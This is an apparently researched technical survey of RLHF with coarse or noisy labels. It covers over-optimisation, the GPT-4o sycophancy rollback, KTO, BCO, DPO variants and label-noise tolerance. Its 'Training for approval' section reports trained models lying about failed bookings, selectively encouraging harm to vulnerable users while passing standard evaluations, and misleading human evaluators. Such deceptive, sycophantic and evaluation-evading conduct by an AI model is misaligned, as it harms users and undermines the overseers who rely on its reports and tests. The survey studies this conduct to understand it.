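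To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gain was linear in √(ln M), where M is the number of labelled pairs. For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation, but a fit to ln M explained 99.0%, so only the results for the larger proxies support the square root. Labels sampled with Bradley–Terry noise, which flipped a third of them, gave the same trend with a slightly looser fit. If the trend continues, increasing the number of pairs from 300,000 to 150 million would add only about three-quarters as much gain as increasing it from 600 to 300,000 did.

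The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Part of the measured benefit of more labels therefore comes from covering more prompts. The team also selected and reweighted responses that the starting model had already written, rather than training a policy, which could have moved further from that model.

A developer can also collect new labels as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting the same distance into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds β · d · ln k to the final reward. The second round adds 0.69 times β · d, and the fourth adds only 0.29 times β · d. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds with small models and a simulated rater. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round and gains flattened after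 about three rounds, but a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method tested. Training each reward model on the labels from all the rounds so far helped most. Starting each round from the previous policy often failed because the policy couldn't recover from early over-optimisation. Restarting from the supervised model was safer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic GPT-4o update is the best-known public case of a coarse reward going wrong in a product. OpenAI says it builds such updates by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. This one combined a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data, among others. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

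A new reward can weaken an old one without contradicting it on most responses. Suppose the main reward subtracts 1 point for flattery and the thumbs signal adds 3. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the total weight, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.6 points. If it has 30%, flattery raises the combined reward by 0.2 points, and training will increase flattery. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published its weights, but a fairly small change in a mixture of rewards can turn a net penalty into a net reward.

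Before the update launched, OpenAI's automatic evaluations and its A/B test, a small trial with users, generally looked good. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI weighed their impressions against the test results and chose to launch.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see from early usage that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The full rollback to the previous version began on Monday and took about 24 hours. In its first post on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight.

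Press reports make the decision look more deliberate. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

We can't tell from OpenAI's account how much the thumbs-based reward contributed, because the company published neither a version of the model trained without it nor a curve of reward against quality. Memory may also have contributed, since the company had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, received puzzling emails in March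 from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The April update may therefore have strengthened a tendency that the model already had.

### Training for approval

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of training on approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had already been safety-trained. They trained it over several rounds using only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

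In one setting, the user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it admitted the error, so the policy learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users tempted by drugs, violence or theft rated encouragement highly, and the policy learned to encourage them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model had almost never shown it in most settings.

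Not all real users reward bad advice, so the team repeated the drug-and-violence setting with only 2% of users who did. The policy learned to encourage these vulnerable users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It could tell the two groups apart because the conversations included some background on each user, so each group's ratings could train a different response. If the policy had to treat everyone alike, the majority's ratings would have outweighed the minority's. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this policy and the starting model.

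Two remedies helped only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even at 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on the standard tests. Having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the policy stopped lying about the booking and learned to earn reward by talking users out of travelling, which the filter didn't catch. For example, it raised doubts about the weather.

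Williams and colleagues simulated all their users and deliberately wrote some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiments show what a policy can learn from such ratings, but not how many real people give them. A small share might be enough, since 2% of users was enough in the simulation.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each program. The evaluators didn't know whether a response came from the model before or after training.

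| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong responses accepted, before training | Wrong responses accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

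Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The trained story model cited invented evidence that people found convincing, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to write. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

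The study became a standard citation for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but its setup had serious faults. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the code cut the stories off after a few hundred tokens, though they averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward model saw the question and the argument but no part of the story. When the critics re-ran the original setup, the policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time. On most questions the policy could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so the policy could raise its reward only by sounding right.

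Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults and switched to a newer Llama model. The policy's accuracy then rose with the proxy reward during training, from 49% to 72%. They attribute the original effect to the missing story text. However, when they cut the text again but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model, or the step-by-step reasoning they also introduced, must therefore account for some of the difference.

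The original team's reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique. They say that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because a person with three minutes can't check a long text either. Their reason for withholding the story is somewhat persuasive, since a user who doesn't know the tax rule is in the same position as that reward model. But cutting off the inputs means that the policy couldn't have learned to be right even under a perfect judge, and a competent developer wouldn't train it that way.

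Carroll also helped lead the simulated-user study, and the critics agree that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. They dispute the size of the effect in ordinary training on paid raters' judgements. They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation, so the programming result in particular remains open. In that setting, the program had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, a smaller fault than the one in the story task.

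## Losses that learn from a bare good-or-bad label

Most remedies for a weak reward improve the labels or the reward model that generalizes them to other responses. Others keep the labels and change the loss function. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) made the strongest case for this approach. The researchers found that a reward of +1 for a good response and −1 for a bad one could often match a more elaborate method. Their explanation was that such a simple reward is enough if the loss has the right inductive bias, meaning the assumptions it makes about how to treat each example. If so, a developer with only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could train a language model without preference pairs or a reward model.

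### The reward inside a policy

Written out in full, the policy that maximises a reward r minus the KL penalty is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses to prompt x add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

Any policy can therefore be used as a reward model. The log-ratio in this formula is the implicit reward, s(x, y). It is 0.69 if the policy is twice as likely as the reference model to write a response, and −0.69 if it is half as likely. We can't compute Z(x), because it sums over every possible response, but it is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

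DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this to skip the reward model. It puts the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ( β · [ s(x, y_w) − s(x, y_l) ] ).

Both responses answer the same prompt, so the unknown Z(x) cancels. DPO trains the policy on a fixed set of pairs without generating new responses, so it takes much less compute than ordinary RLHF.

The loss depends only on the gap between two implicit rewards, so it doesn't determine either of them. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 20 and that of the rejected one by 40. The gap then favours the preferred response by 20 and the loss is close to its minimum, but the policy has almost stopped writing the response that people liked. The lost probability goes to responses that nobody judged. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for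 Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination and treat it as the root of over-optimisation in DPO. When they used DPO to train a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's public preference data, the model's answers grew sharply longer and its win rate fell as training went on.

DPO can also fail on pairs whose two responses are nearly the same. In the tool-use data of *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025), the wrong call often differs from the right one only in the value of one parameter. The tokens before that value have identical contexts in both calls, so their gradients cancel exactly and DPO learns only from the value and the tokens after it. DPO failed on this data, and the paper's analysis attributes the failure to the similarity, even though ignoring the shared beginning is good credit assignment in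 principle.

### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

A thumbs-up comes without a rejected partner, so nothing cancels Z(x), and an implicit reward of 2 is neither high nor low in itself. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), the method that Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed, supplies the missing zero with a reference point z:

loss for a good response = λ_good · [ 1 − σ( β · (s − z) ) ]

loss for a bad response = λ_bad · [ 1 − σ( β · (z − s) ) ].

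With β = 0.5, z = 1 and both weights λ equal to 1, a response with an implicit reward of 2 gives σ(0.5 · (2 − 1)) ≈ 0.62. If the user marked the response good, its loss is 0.38, and training lowers the loss by making the response more probable. If the user marked it bad, its loss is 0.62, and training makes it less probable.

KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge monetary gambles. People in their experiments judged outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, felt each additional dollar less, and typically weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. KTO borrows the reference point and the flattening at both ends, but not the aversion to losses. Its weights for good and bad examples, λ_good and λ_bad, both default to 1. For unbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5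 times the total weight of the bad ones. With ten bad examples for every good one and λ_bad at 1, λ_good would be 10 to 15. They also acknowledge that people almost certainly judge text differently from money, which is why the case for using KTO has to rest on experiments.

Ideally, z is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model for that prompt, which is the average implicit reward of the current policy's responses. If raising the probability of a good response also moves the policy far from the reference model, z rises too and the loss barely improves. Measuring z exactly would require sampling, so the standard code estimates it from the training batch. It pairs each prompt with the response to the next prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. The matching responses would give a poor estimate because they are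 often clear examples of good or bad answers. Fixing z at zero lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

### Which examples get the biggest push

The two losses differ most on examples that the policy currently gets badly wrong. For a good response, KTO multiplies the gradient of its log-probability by

λ_good · β · σ(d) · (1 − σ(d)), where d = β · (s − z).

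This is largest at the reference point and fades towards zero on both sides. DPO multiplies the gradient by β · (1 − σ(β · gap)), where the gap is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. With β = 0.5 and a weight of 1, the multipliers are:

| Distance from the reference point (KTO), or gap between the two responses (DPO) | KTO, response marked good | DPO, preferred response |
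|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.003 | 0.497 |
| −2 | 0.098 | 0.366 |
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| +2 | 0.098 | 0.134 |
| +10 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

DPO and KTO both stop updating the policy on examples it already handles well. When the policy strongly prefers the response labeled worse in a pair, DPO makes its largest updates and KTO makes almost none. This protects a policy trained with KTO from mistaken labels, without the estimate of the error rate that losses designed for wrong labels use. However, KTO also fails to learn hard examples whose labels are correct.

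The constant β sets how far from the reference point an example must be before KTO largely ignores it. With the usual value of 0.1, an example at a distance of 10 still gets 79% of the maximum weight in the gradient, while one at a distance of 50 gets under 3%. A 1,000-token answer reaches a distance of about 50 if each token becomes 5% less probable.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the shape of the curve by replacing it with a logarithm that keeps pushing the model on examples it handles badly, as DPO does. The GSM8K score fell from 53.5% to 42.5%, close to the 40.0% that DPO reached on the same data. KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO on GSM8K is its largest on any benchmark in the paper. The GSM8K scores in that comparison are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 problems, so the lead is probably 27 problems.

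### The experiments of 2024

For their main comparison, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven models on a mixture of three public preference datasets. Four of the models were Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, and three were Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the target answers from supervised fine-tuning.

The simplest method was an offline variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT. It used only the responses already in the dataset, gave each preferred response a reward of +1 and each rejected one −1, and limited how far the policy could move from the reference model. It did as well as DPO for every model except the 30-billion-parameter Llama, where it did much worse. It was also sensitive to its settings and sometimes unstable.

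Up to 7 billion parameters, offline PPO matched DPO mostly because no method improved much on supervised fine-tuning alone. Differences between methods became statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters up. The evidence that rewards of +1 and −1 are enough therefore comes mainly from the 13-billion-parameter Llama, and the result at the next size up contradicts it.

KTO did better, and after supervised fine-tuning it was competitive with DPO at every model size. Without supervised fine-tuning, it beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models. Models trained with DPO without supervised fine-tuning tended to ramble and invent whole conversations, while those trained with KTO kept their answers at roughly the original length.

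The team also tested whether KTO needs balanced data. They discarded up to 90% of the good examples before training the 7-billion-parameter Llama and raised λ_good to 13.33 to compensate. KTO still beat DPO trained on the full dataset, although DPO performed poorly at that size.

### What +1 and −1 still carry

DPO and offline PPO had the same information, so the offline PPO result doesn't show that a loss can replace missing information. Given 100 preference pairs, DPO learns from 100 choices. Offline PPO gets 200 rewards, but the −1 for one response in each pair follows from the +1 for the other, so the rewards record the same 100 choices. These labels hold at most 100 bits, or about 36 if they are as noisy as those of InstructGPT's contractors. The reward is coarse, but unlike a random reward, it records which response a person preferred.

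Offline PPO uses rewards of +1 and −1 instead of a reward model's estimates of how much better one response is than another. Those estimates matter most for responses that nobody has judged, and an offline method never generates any. The result is good evidence that developers can skip the reward model when they train only on labelled text, but it is little evidence about training on newly generated responses, which have no +1 or −1 until someone judges them.

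The binary labels in these experiments were also better than real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues made them by splitting preference pairs, calling the preferred response good and the rejected one bad, which they describe as a naive assumption. "Good" therefore means "better than another answer to the same prompt", according to a rater who saw both, so the rater's strictness cancels out as in any preference pair. To test KTO on unpaired data, the team also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. KTO still won 63.1% of comparisons with the target answers, against 60.0% for DPO on the full pairs, but its labels still came from raters comparing two responses.

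Guo and colleagues offer better support for the claim that the loss matters. They show that the DPO loss, taken over all possible pairs, has the same gradient as a sum of two parts. The first raises or lowers each response's log-probability in proportion to how far its average chance of beating the others is above or below one half. The second pulls the policy towards the reference model and doesn't depend on the labels. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can stand in for the first part, as a single noisy measurement of the response's quality. The second part should cover every possible response, but standard DPO applies it only to the labelled ones, so it only loosely constrains the overall probabilities.

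Their remedy treats all unlabelled responses as a single item, whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled ones. The penalty can then cover all responses with almost no extra computation, and a constant α sets its strength. They tested this by discarding 99% of the good examples in Anthropic's data, leaving about one good example for every hundred bad ones, and measuring win rates against the dataset's preferred answers. KTO scored 22.6%, and their loss scored 5.6% with α at 2.5. Both of these policies produced many repeated and meaningless tokens. With α at 17.5, their loss scored 57.2%, slightly more than the 53.4% it had reached on the full dataset.

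The same labels thus produced either a useless policy or a good one, depending on one constant in the loss. A stronger penalty adds no information, but it keeps the policy from losing its general abilities while it learns what to avoid. The lead over the full dataset probably comes from the extra tuning, since removing good examples seems unlikely to help.

With 99% of the bad examples missing instead, KTO scored 48.3%, so good examples seem to be more useful than bad ones. A bad label lowers the probability of one response without indicating which other response should replace it. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same asymmetry in a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text in parallel instead of writing it from left to right.

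### Treating the label as a classification problem

When responses are labeled only "good" or "bad", the obvious approach is to train a classifier. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) does this with the implicit reward as the classifier's score. Its method, BCO, uses the loss −log σ(β·s − δ) for a good response and −log σ(δ − β·s) for a bad one, where δ is the reference point.

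They prove that for any good and bad response to the same prompt, these two losses add up to more than the DPO loss. The proof takes one line. For any numbers a and b,

(1 + e^(−a)) · (1 + e^(−b)) = 1 + e^(−a) + e^(−b) + e^(−(a+b)) > 1 + e^(−(a+b)).

Taking logarithms turns the left side into the classifier's two losses and the right side into the DPO loss. Lowering the classifier's loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, even though the classifier never compares two responses.

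The classifier's loss is a useful upper bound on the DPO loss only if the two are close, which depends on δ. Suppose the scaled implicit reward β·s is 4 for the good response and 2 for the bad one. The DPO loss is 0.13. With δ = 0, the classifier's loss is 2.15, nearly all of it from the bad response, because its scaled reward is positive. With δ = 3, halfway between the two rewards, the classifier's loss falls to 0.63. Real binary data has no pairs, so BCO sets δ halfway between the average scaled reward of the good responses and that of the bad ones. BCO's δ therefore marks a boundary between good and bad responses, whereas KTO's reference point measures how far the policy has drifted on mismatched prompts and responses.

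BCO also corrects for a problem that paired data avoids. If an assistant writes well and codes badly, most thumbs-up ratings will come from writing prompts and most thumbs-down ratings from coding prompts, and a policy may learn about the prompts instead of the answers. BCO weights each bad example by the ratio of its kind of prompt's frequency among the good examples to its frequency among the bad ones. A small classifier estimates this ratio from the prompt's text. The correction assumes that the two sets differ only in their mix of prompts.

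These losses produced modest gains. Jung and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on simulated good-or-bad labels, counting a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. The model trained with the plain classifier loss won 12.2% of comparisons against answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Shifting the reference point raised this to 13.8%, and BCO with both corrections reached 16.2%. KTO did not improve the same small model on two of the three datasets. On paired data from Anthropic, KTO gained about half as much over supervised fine-tuning as DPO did, while the classifier with the shifted reference point beat DPO in two of four combinations of model and dataset.

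BCO's logarithmic loss still has a large gradient when a response labeled good has a very low implicit reward, so it lacks KTO's protection against wrong labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that this kind of curve performed much worse than KTO's, but they tested it with KTO's reference point. Together, the two papers suggest that the choice of reference point may matter as much as the shape of the curve.

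### Do pairs still win?

Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves expect DPO to do better when the preference pairs are clean and consistent, because KTO may then ignore hard examples that are worth learning. They suggest a lower β and more passes through the data to reduce this underfitting. They expect KTO to have the better worst-case outcome when raters disagree.

*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* compares DPO with KTO when raters disagree, for example when 60% prefer A to B. DPO moves the policy until β · (s_A − s_B) equals log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, where s is the log of a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. With β = 0.1, A ends up about 58 times more probable relative to B than it was under the reference model. If the reference model favoured B by more than that, the policy still writes B more often, even though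 most raters prefer A. KTO with equal weights and a fixed reference point keeps raising the probability of A relative to B.

KTO keeps pushing the model toward the majority's judgment, no matter how small the majority is. A 51 to 49 split makes it push more slowly than a 99 to 1 split, but it never stops. DPO stops at a point that reflects the size of the majority, and KTO loses that information. This is an advantage if the minority is mistaken and a drawback if the minority simply wants something else.

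Later comparisons have not produced a consistent winner. In *Unified Preference Optimization*, an outside team (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) reran the main methods on Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 13 billion parameters. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained newer models on one kind of text and tested them on another.

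| Study | What the score measures | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Chat answers that people preferred to the target answer | 62.1% | 72.9% |
| Badrinath and colleagues | Answers that GPT-4 Turbo preferred to the target answer, five models | 22.4% | 20.2% |
| Guo and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for length | 18.4% | 17.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | IFEval, a test of following exact instructions | 19.2% | 25.7% |
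| Guo and colleagues | ARC, school science questions | 61.8% | 55.4% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | News summaries, after training on summaries of Reddit posts | 58.1% | 51.1% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Safe answers about violence, after training on cybercrime | 58.1% | 76.5% |

Only the first row is based on human judgments. Early tests of KTO relied mostly on GPT-4 as the judge, so Ethayarajh and colleagues had people repeat one comparison on 214 prompts, leaving out coding and other specialist questions. People put KTO ahead of DPO by about 11 points, compared with about 5 for GPT-4, so GPT-4 had not inflated KTO's lead in this comparison. But people agreed with GPT-4 on only 66% to 69% of individual answers, and nobody repeated the check on the larger set of models.

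In the rerun by Badrinath and colleagues, offline PPO with the simple reward won 31.7% of comparisons, only slightly more than the 29.4% for supervised fine-tuning alone. Most of the gap between offline PPO and the other two methods, DPO and KTO, therefore comes from those two making the model worse. On the Pythia models, DPO and KTO often produced answers five to ten times as long as they should have been. All the methods shared the same settings as far as possible, which may have suited some better than others. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO's best learning rate is usually two to ten times DPO's.

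Code allows a better test of the prediction that DPO outperforms KTO on clean data, because unit tests rarely mislabel a program. Besides their work with function-level labels, Nechnech and colleagues trained models with both losses on the same pool of passing and failing programs, which DPO used in pairs and KTO used one at a time. Across seven scores, the two never differed by more than 1.2 points, and neither was consistently ahead. Perhaps DPO had no advantage because whether a program passes a test doesn't depend on any other program, so pairing it with a failing one adds little.

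### New domains and individual users

Karouzos and colleagues also measured how much the loss matters compared with the training data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using human preferences about Reddit summaries and tested it on news articles, with GPT-5 nano comparing each summary with a human-written one. KTO without prior supervised fine-tuning generalised poorly, winning 79% of comparisons on Reddit posts but only 41% on news. After supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries, KTO won 51% on news, DPO 58%, and GRPO, which trains on fresh responses, 59%.

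They then had a larger model write summaries of news articles and built a training set that treated each as better than the original human-written summary. With these labels, KTO won 83% of comparisons on news and DPO 79%. Supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's summaries, without preference training, also won 83%. Changing the data moved the score by 20 to 30 points, compared with a few points from changing the loss. Cutting the new data by 90% made almost no difference, so its relevance mattered more than its volume.

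The gain came with a drawback that the judge's scores did not reflect. About 10% of the summaries followed the same template, even for unrelated articles, opening with "The article discusses" and continuing with what the author argues. The share was roughly the same in the larger model's own writing but only 0.2% in the human summaries. None of the losses corrected for this, because the labels rewarded it.

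The choice of loss did affect safety. Without prior supervised fine-tuning, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model gave safe answers to 76% of prompts about violence after KTO and 58% after DPO, although both had trained only on cybercrime. In another run, 96% of responses were safe after supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's answers. Adding DPO cut this to 63%, while adding KTO kept it above 95%. Adding DPO did not cause a similar drop in the Llama model.

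Binary labels suit personalisation because a person's past writing contains no rejected alternatives. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat a user's own texts as good examples and other people's texts as bad ones. Nobody disliked the "bad" texts, and most of what they contain is competent writing that resembles the user's own. A standard binary loss would penalise that competence along with the differences in style.

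Ma and colleagues' correction estimates how much the user's own texts and other people's texts have in common, as a number α between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the α of Guo and colleagues). It computes the loss from treating other people's texts as bad, subtracts α times the loss from treating the user's own texts as bad, and divides the result by 1 − α. If the result is negative, the method uses zero, so that the policy can't benefit from overcorrection. The method also keeps a separate running average of the implicit reward for each group, because other people's texts far outnumber the user's. Ma and colleagues argue that BCO's joint estimate would otherwise drift towards the larger group and stop marking the boundary between the two.

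The method outperformed the baselines, including KTO and BCO, on tasks such as writing headlines and reviews in a user's style. The scores measured word overlap with the user's own text, which rewards imitation and doesn't show whether the user would have liked the output.

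## Losses that allow for wrong labels

KTO's fading gradient gives a policy some protection from mistaken labels, but KTO does not estimate how often labels are wrong. Other methods start from such an estimate, or from an assumption about the kind of mistakes people make. The simplest assumption is random error, where the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the response is good.

Let ρ+ be the false-positive rate, the chance that a bad response gets a good mark, and ρ− the false-negative rate, the chance that a good response gets a bad mark. Good responses then earn good marks with probability 1 − ρ− and bad ones with probability ρ+. The difference is

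J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−,

which statisticians call Youden's index. Perfect labels give J = 1 and coin flips give J = 0. A baseline removes whatever good and bad responses have in common, so on average the update shrinks by the factor J, as Gupta and Joshi show. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the marks, which adds a further factor.

If ρ+ = 0.2 and ρ− = 0.3, good responses get good marks 70% of the time and bad responses get them 20% of the time. J is then 0.5, so the signal is half as strong as with correct labels. Random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the policy needs about four times as many samples for the same precision, if the other noise in the update stays the same.

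That condition holds when half the responses are good, because the variance of the marks is then 0.2475, close to the 0.25 for perfect marks. If only one response in twenty is good, false positives far outnumber real successes. The variance is then 0.174, compared with 0.0475 for perfect marks, and the policy needs about 15 times as many samples as it would with perfect marks.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out where training ends up in an idealised model of GRPO. Without a KL penalty, bad responses eventually die out if J is positive, and label noise affects only how fast this happens. If J is zero the policy drifts, and if J is negative it gets worse.

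The difference in speed can be large. With perfect labels, the share of bad responses eventually falls as 1/t², where t is training time, so cutting it tenfold requires training about three times as long. With any false negatives it falls as 1/t, and the same cut requires training ten times as long. Real training runs stop well before they converge. In the paper's experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model writing Python, the pass rate after training was 20.8% with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

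### How much random error training survives

Some models tolerate far more than this. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the reward on a random share of them. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, started at 5% and peaked at 75.9% with clean rewards and 72.0% with rewards reversed on 40% of the training problems. Training collapsed when the share reached 50%, where J is zero.

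Each reversal applied to every response to a question, so training penalized right answers and rewarded wrong ones on 40% of the questions. The model still improved, presumably because behaviors that help on one question also help on others, and questions with correct labels outnumbered those with reversed labels by three to two.

Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% at a reversal rate of 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak reasoning before reinforcement learning. But *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained the same model with up to 20% of rewards flipped, and its peak scores were between 0.643 and 0.678, compared with 0.658 for clean rewards. Each setting was run only once, and the final scores were well below the peaks both with and without noise.

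The effect of wrong labels also depends on whether they apply to whole groups of responses or to individual ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, the same work found that flipping the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups lowered performance by at most two points, while flipping the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. Lv and colleagues had expected individual flips to do less harm.

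Other tests confirm that tolerance for wrong labels depends on the model and the task. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels corrupted, while Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse when 50% were corrupted. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with corrupted labels as with clean ones, which suggests that it was memorising wrong answers.

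*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of error. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answer keys rose, with a measurable drop at 20% to 30% and a drop of 8.6 points on MATH-500 when every key was wrong. Gupta and Joshi trace the disagreement to the kind of error. These wrong keys were the model's own mistakes, so the reward favoured the errors that the model was inclined to make, whereas random errors don't favour any particular mistake.

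### From answer keys to human raters

If a rater picks the wrong response in a preference pair with probability ε, then J = 1 − 2ε. The agreement between InstructGPT's contractors implies 84% accuracy, which gives J = 0.68 and roughly doubles the number of labels needed. The 75% accuracy implied for Anthropic's crowd workers gives J = 0.5. By this measure, both groups' labels are much less noisy than the rewards in the 40% experiment, where J was 0.2.

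Lv and colleagues tested how far this tolerance extends to open-ended questions. They trained a reward model on human judgements of answers to about 38,500 such questions, and saved versions that agreed with held-out human labels 85%, 75% and 65% of the time. They then trained a policy with each version and had GPT-4o compare the policies' answers to 200 prompts. Measured by wins minus losses, the 85% version's policy led the 75% version's by only 4 points but the 65% version's by 25. Three graduate students judged them similarly.

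This supports tolerating a moderate amount of error in reward models, but less than in mathematics, and only for a narrower range of errors than human raters make. If raters share a preference for long answers, the held-out labels contain it too, so a reward model that learns it looks accurate. In mathematics, an answer key can check four times as many responses at almost no extra cost, while four times as many human labels cost four times as much.

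### Correcting the label inside the loss

Several losses build an error rate into DPO. Write z for β times the gap in implicit reward between the preferred and the rejected response, so that DPO's loss is L(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), and suppose that a share ε of the labels is reversed. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, smooths the label by mixing in a little of the opposite one:

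(1 − ε) · L(z) + ε · L(−z).

Robust DPO (rDPO), a 2024 method, subtracts the opposite label instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

[ (1 − ε) · L(z) − ε · L(−z) ] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaging over random reversals cancels the L(−z) terms and leaves L(z), the loss on the correct label. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero because the labels are pure noise.

Since L(−z) = L(z) + z, cDPO simplifies to L(z) + εz and rDPO to L(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε). One penalises a large gap and the other rewards it. Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and 20% of the labels are then reversed at random. A wins 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 68% of the recorded comparisons. The z that matches the true preference is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. With plenty of labels for the pair, the losses settle as follows:

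| Loss | Formula for one pair | Error assumed | Where z settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | L(z) | None | 0.75 |
| cDPO | L(z) + εz | Random, at a known rate | 0.44 |
| rDPO | L(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε) | Random, at a known rate | 1.39 |
| IPO | (z − c)² | None, but limits the gap to c | 0.36c (0.60c with clean labels) |
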